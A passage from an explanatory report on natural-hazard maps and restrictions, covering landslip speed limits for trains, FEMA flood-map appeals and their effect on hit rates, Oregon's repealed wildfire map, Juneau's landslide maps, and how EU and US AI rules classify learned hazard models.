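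A speed limit can prevent a train from hitting landslip debris or make the collision less severe. A train that slows by 0.9 metres per second every second needs about 590 metres to stop from 73 mph and about 180 metres from 40 mph. If it hits the debris at 40 mph, it has 30% of the kinetic energy it would have at 73 mph.

Deciding how many places to restrict is difficult. Suppose a storm covers 2,000 slopes, engineers have graded 400 of them as poor, and 60% of failures happen on those 400. Slowing trains only there would cover 60% of the failures while affecting a fifth of the slopes. The other 40% would happen where trains were running at full speed. These could easily include the failure of a forgotten drain like the one at Carmont, because engineers cannot grade something missing from their records. Slowing trains across the whole storm area would cover that failure too, but would cause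 much longer delays.

Neither Network Rail nor Alaska's road agency appears to have published the two figures that would best show how well its restrictions work. One is the share of slides onto the track or road that happened during a restriction. The other is the hours of restriction per such slide. Passenger deaths are too rare to use instead, since a railway with a poor system could go ten years without one.

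### Appeals by owners

Owners can also start a site check by disputing a map. Many have a strong reason to dispute FEMA's flood maps, which determine which Americans with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance. An owner can hire a surveyor to measure the lowest ground touching the house. If that ground is at or above the mapped level of the 1% flood, FEMA can issue a Letter of Map Amendment, which takes the house out of the high-risk zone.

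The survey checks the map's ground height but not its flood level. If the mapped flood level is 52.4 metres and the surveyor finds the ground at 52.6, FEMA removes the house from the zone. But if a real 1% flood would reach 52.8 metres, the house belonged in the zone and the amendment is wrong.

People can also challenge the flood level while a new map is still a draft. ASFPM's *FEMA's National Flood Mapping Program and the Importance of Flood Hazard Identification* (2025) explains that citizens can typically request all the model's inputs and outputs and submit anything from a small correction to a complete reanalysis. Professional engineers also certify the work. ASFPM represents floodplain managers, who depend on FEMA's maps, so it is not neutral about commercial alternatives. But it is right that property owners cannot rerun a proprietary model this way, and even Florida's review of insurers'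 loss models does not let them. People also cannot appeal where no map exists, and ASFPM reports that about two-thirds of American streams, rivers and coastlines are unmapped.

As with First Street's scores, owners mostly dispute high ratings, so appeals can add misses while they remove false alarms. Suppose a map covers 10,000 homes, and the owners of 80 homes rated high win appeals. Sixty of those homes are safe, but 20 are dangerous and win because of a poor survey or a wrong flood level:

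| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous homes rated high | 900 | 880 |
| Dangerous homes rated low (misses) | 100 | 120 |
| Safe homes rated high (false alarms) | 100 | 40 |
| Safe homes rated low | 8,900 | 8,960 |

The map now has 160 errors instead of 200, so its overall accuracy has improved, but its hit rate has fallen from 90% to 88%. An agency could limit this drop by checking a random sample of low-rated homes whenever it reviews a batch of appeals.

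Property owners' objections can end a map, as happened with Oregon's wildfire map. A 2021 law required the state forestry department to publish a statewide map, and scientists at Oregon State University based it on fire simulations. The department released it in June 2022 and withdrew it that August after protests from owners, many of whom feared higher insurance and building costs. A revised map followed in January 2025. It put about 106,000 properties, or 6% of the total, under new requirements for fire-resistant building and for clearing vegetation, and owners had 60 days to appeal. State legislators then voted to repeal the map and its requirements, and the governor signed the repeal in July 2025.

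Many owners complained that the map did not account for work they had done, such as clearing brush around the house. The map showed the hazard from climate, weather, terrain and vegetation, not the vulnerability of each building, so this was a fair objection to the requirements but not evidence of an error in the map. An owner who showed that an irrigated field had been mapped as dry grass would have found an error. The repeal ended the appeals that could have revealed how common such errors were.

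Juneau commissioned its 2022 landslide and avalanche maps from TetraTech. Many residents worried that the new maps would make it harder to insure or sell their homes. In December 2023, the city's assembly decided against using the new landslide maps to regulate building and dropped the restrictions based on the old ones. Neither decision was a test of whether the slopes were safe, and Fischer and colleagues still used the avalanche part of TetraTech's study to check their simulations.

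### What AI rules add

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, state its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The training and test data must also suit the place where the system will be used. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties for these uses until 2 December 2027.

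American federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the conditions of actual use. The agency must also assess the system's likely effects, monitor it once it is in use and train the people who oversee it. If a supplier withholds the model and its data, the agency can test the system by submitting cases and examining the results. The memorandum does not bind private companies or state agencies, such as Alaska's road agency.

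Both sets of rules exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Whether a map falls under them therefore depends on how it works as well as on what people do with it:

| Map and use | EU AI Act | US federal memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model that closes a road automatically | High-risk | High-impact if a federal agency uses it |
| Learned map that ranks emergency calls during a flood | High-risk, under a separate category for emergency dispatch | High-impact if a federal agency uses it |
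| Learned model that recommends train speeds | Not in the road-traffic category; separate rail law may apply | High-impact if a federal agency relies mainly on it |
| Learned map that shows planners where to require a site study | Probably not high-risk | Unclear, because the study may be the main basis for the decision |
| Avalanche simulation with fixed rules, like the Alaskan one | Probably not AI under the Act | Probably not AI under the memorandum |

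The planning map is the most troubling case because an expert may never assess a plot that the map leaves unmarked. If none does, the map's label is effectively the final decision, even though the map looks like a harmless first step and the law may treat it as preparation for an expert's judgment.

Neither set of rules specifies a minimum hit rate or requires checks at random sites, which the EPA requires for lists of lead-free pipes. Makers of road-traffic systems can also assess their own compliance with the AI Act, without an outside inspector. A maker could report accuracy from a random split of a landslide inventory, so a road agency buying the system would still need to ask how far the test slopes were from the training slopes.
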